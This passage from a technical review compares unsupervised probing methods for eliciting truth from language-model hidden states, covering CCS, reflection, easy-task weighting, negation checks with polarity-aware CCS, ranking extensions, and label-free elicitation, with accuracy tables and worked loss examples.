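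Schouten and colleagues describe reflection as more stable than CCS and otherwise similar in behaviour and performance, but CCS did better in their results on Llama-2-7B. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy at its best layer.

| Dataset | Premise in the training texts? | CCS | Reflection | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 71 | 63 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 91 | 87 | 96 |
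| SNLI | No | 70 | 63 | 84 |
| SNLI | Yes | 92 | 88 | 94 |

CCS was 4 to 8 points more accurate in every row, so any gain in stability came with some loss of accuracy. The paper doesn't compare the two methods across seeds. The best support for the idea comes from the closely related difference form, which has no random start and nearly matched CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable.

Reflection may be more useful for interventions. When the researchers shifted the hidden states of premises in Llama-2-13B along the direction found by reflection, the model's assessment of the conclusions changed more than it did with the direction from logistic regression. But reflection doesn't resolve the sign ambiguity. One reflection probe on the same model was right about only 12% of the picture claims, as an accurate probe would be if its sign were reversed.

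### Labels from an easier task

CCS finds features that stand out in the hard questions, whether or not they relate to truth. Labels from an easy task can rule out some of the wrong features, but a probe trained only on that task may not work on the hard questions. Canavan and colleagues tried to address both problems by training one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on an easy task. The easy task was to judge which of two numbers is larger.

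They also combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least one would track truth. The probes were either random directions or the leading principal components of the differences within pairs. There were two ways of weighting them:

- *Consensus* adds the probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current combination on more than half of the training questions, and −1 otherwise.
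- *Easy-task weighting* measures each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons and gives the better probes exponentially more weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

Combining principal components worked best on PolitiFact's political statements, where it was the only method that followed the factual labels more closely than the political ones. This makes sense if political leaning dominates the first component and factual accuracy appears in a later one. Schouten and Bloem found truth in later components on several datasets, and on SNLI the first and third components were each 77% accurate alone. However, the same combinations still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness in comments from a news site.

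The mixed loss and the combinations were all worse than the easy labels alone at detecting malicious command sequences on Llama 3.1 70B when at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless. Nearly all the training sequences had the same correct answer, so centring removed most of the truth signal, and the CCS loss may have pulled the probe towards whatever still varied.

None of these methods solved the problem of questions without a definite answer either. The easy-task weighting of principal components also ranked the maths solutions less accurately than the best methods.

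Canavan and colleagues then rescaled the probes to have equal variance on the training set, which stopped a few high-variance directions from dominating the total. This made the combinations less accurate in the professor test, so variance was apparently still somewhat useful for judging which directions to trust, even with a salient distractor present. EleutherAI had reached a similar conclusion with VINC-S, where adding labels helped no more than rewarding variance.

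### Ordinary precautions

Several simpler measures cost little, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct questions | A probe with enough weights can fit any answers | Strong in theory, but few direct tests |
| Weight decay | Weights grow throughout training | Removing it made held-out loss much worse and accuracy slightly worse |
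| Several seeds | Some random starts lead to bad probes | Helps only if the loss identifies a good run |
| A middle layer | Truth may be less prominent near the output | Support from several models, with exceptions |
| Balanced answers | Centring removes part of the truth signal | Clear on film reviews, less consistent on maths |

A linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 entries can fit arbitrary answers to about 2,000 distinct questions almost perfectly, and preventing this takes more questions. More data doesn't help against a distractor that appears throughout the dataset, because the probe can fit the distractor on the new questions too.

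The tests of cluster normalisation add some support for middle layers. In preliminary experiments, probes were most accurate between halfway and nine tenths of the way through the model. EleutherAI chose a specific layer using a rule from the study of quirky models. The rule selects the earliest layer where the AUROC minus 0.5 reaches 95% of its highest value. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88. The rule needs labels, but only for questions like those in the training set.

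### Checking a probe with negated statements

Sadiekh and colleagues developed *polarity-aware CCS* to detect failures under negation. They state that they did not aim to improve accuracy. Their method takes a harmful claim about a group of people and a safe counterpart, such as its negation, and adds "Yes" and "No" to each. This gives four texts and four CCS scores. One of their measures, the *contradiction index*, is

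p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

A probe that ignores the word "not" might score both "Yes" texts 0.9 and both "No" texts 0.1, which gives an index of 0.82. A probe that reverses these scores for the harmful claim has an index of 0.18, and one that scores every text 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse for the models that had separated safe and harmful claims well, but not for the others. The better results therefore seem to depend on the meaning of "not" rather than only on having an extra word.

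The index can detect, without labels, a probe that contradicts itself. But a probe that consistently tracks what most people believe would also have a low index. Truth and social approval are especially hard to tell apart in these experiments because the safe statement in each pair is also the more acceptable one.

### From yes-or-no questions to rankings

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends CCS to ranking tasks such as ordering countries by size. The simplest version applies the original CCS loss to a question about every pair of countries, such as "Is Russia larger than China?" With eight countries, that takes 56 questions if each pair appears in both orders. The answers can also be circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

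Their other versions process each item once, in a text like "The size of China is". The pointwise versions give each item a single score s between 0 and 1, and these scores determine the order, so it can't be circular. For two items A and B, the *margin loss* is

min( max(0, s_A − s_B + 0.2), max(0, s_B − s_A + 0.2) )

The loss is zero when the scores differ by at least 0.2, whichever is higher. For scores of 0.50 and 0.45, it is 0.15. A *triplet loss* compares three items and requires the first to be clearly closer to one of the other two.

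The listwise version considers all the items together. The probe gives each item one score for every rank, which should be close to 1 if the item has at least that rank and close to 0 otherwise. For four countries, the ideal scores are:

| Country | Rank 1 or above | Rank 2 or above | Rank 3 or above | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
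| United States | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The consistency term pushes the columns towards these totals, so that each country gets a different rank. The confidence term pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

Stoehr and colleagues tested six datasets, three based on facts and three on information in the prompt. The ranking probes generally did better than prompting on DeBERTa and GPT-2, which have 100 to 124 million parameters. On the much larger MPT-7B, the gap was smaller, and the probes did about as well as prompting or better. The triplet loss gave the best results overall.

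The main experiment trained and tested each probe on the same list, and lists averaged about 4 to 9 items, depending on the dataset. A probe with hundreds of weights can usually put so few items in any order, so a low loss is weak evidence that the order is right. The scoring also counted a reversed ranking as correct, which means a random ordering of four items gets 69% of the pairwise comparisons right on average. The same rule applied to prompting, so the comparison between the methods is still fair.

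A second experiment, which trained probes on some lists and tested them on others, provides stronger evidence. The probes still found a shared ranking direction, especially when the lists were similar, such as sets of adjectives ordered by intensity. They did not perform much worse than supervised probes.

### Label-free methods without a probe

Other recent work also avoids labels but changes the prompt or the model's weights instead of training a probe. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used internal coherence maximization to train a chat assistant from the base version of Haiku 3.5. The assistant outperformed one trained similarly with human supervision.

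Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that simpler methods could recover most of the benefit of correct labels. With about 2,000 training examples, repeated fine-tuning without labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. With about 30,000 examples it closed less of the gap, because training with labels gained more from the larger dataset. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model new things as well as bringing out what it already knows. They also warn that these methods may fail when a consistent and salient human belief is wrong, a problem CCS shares.
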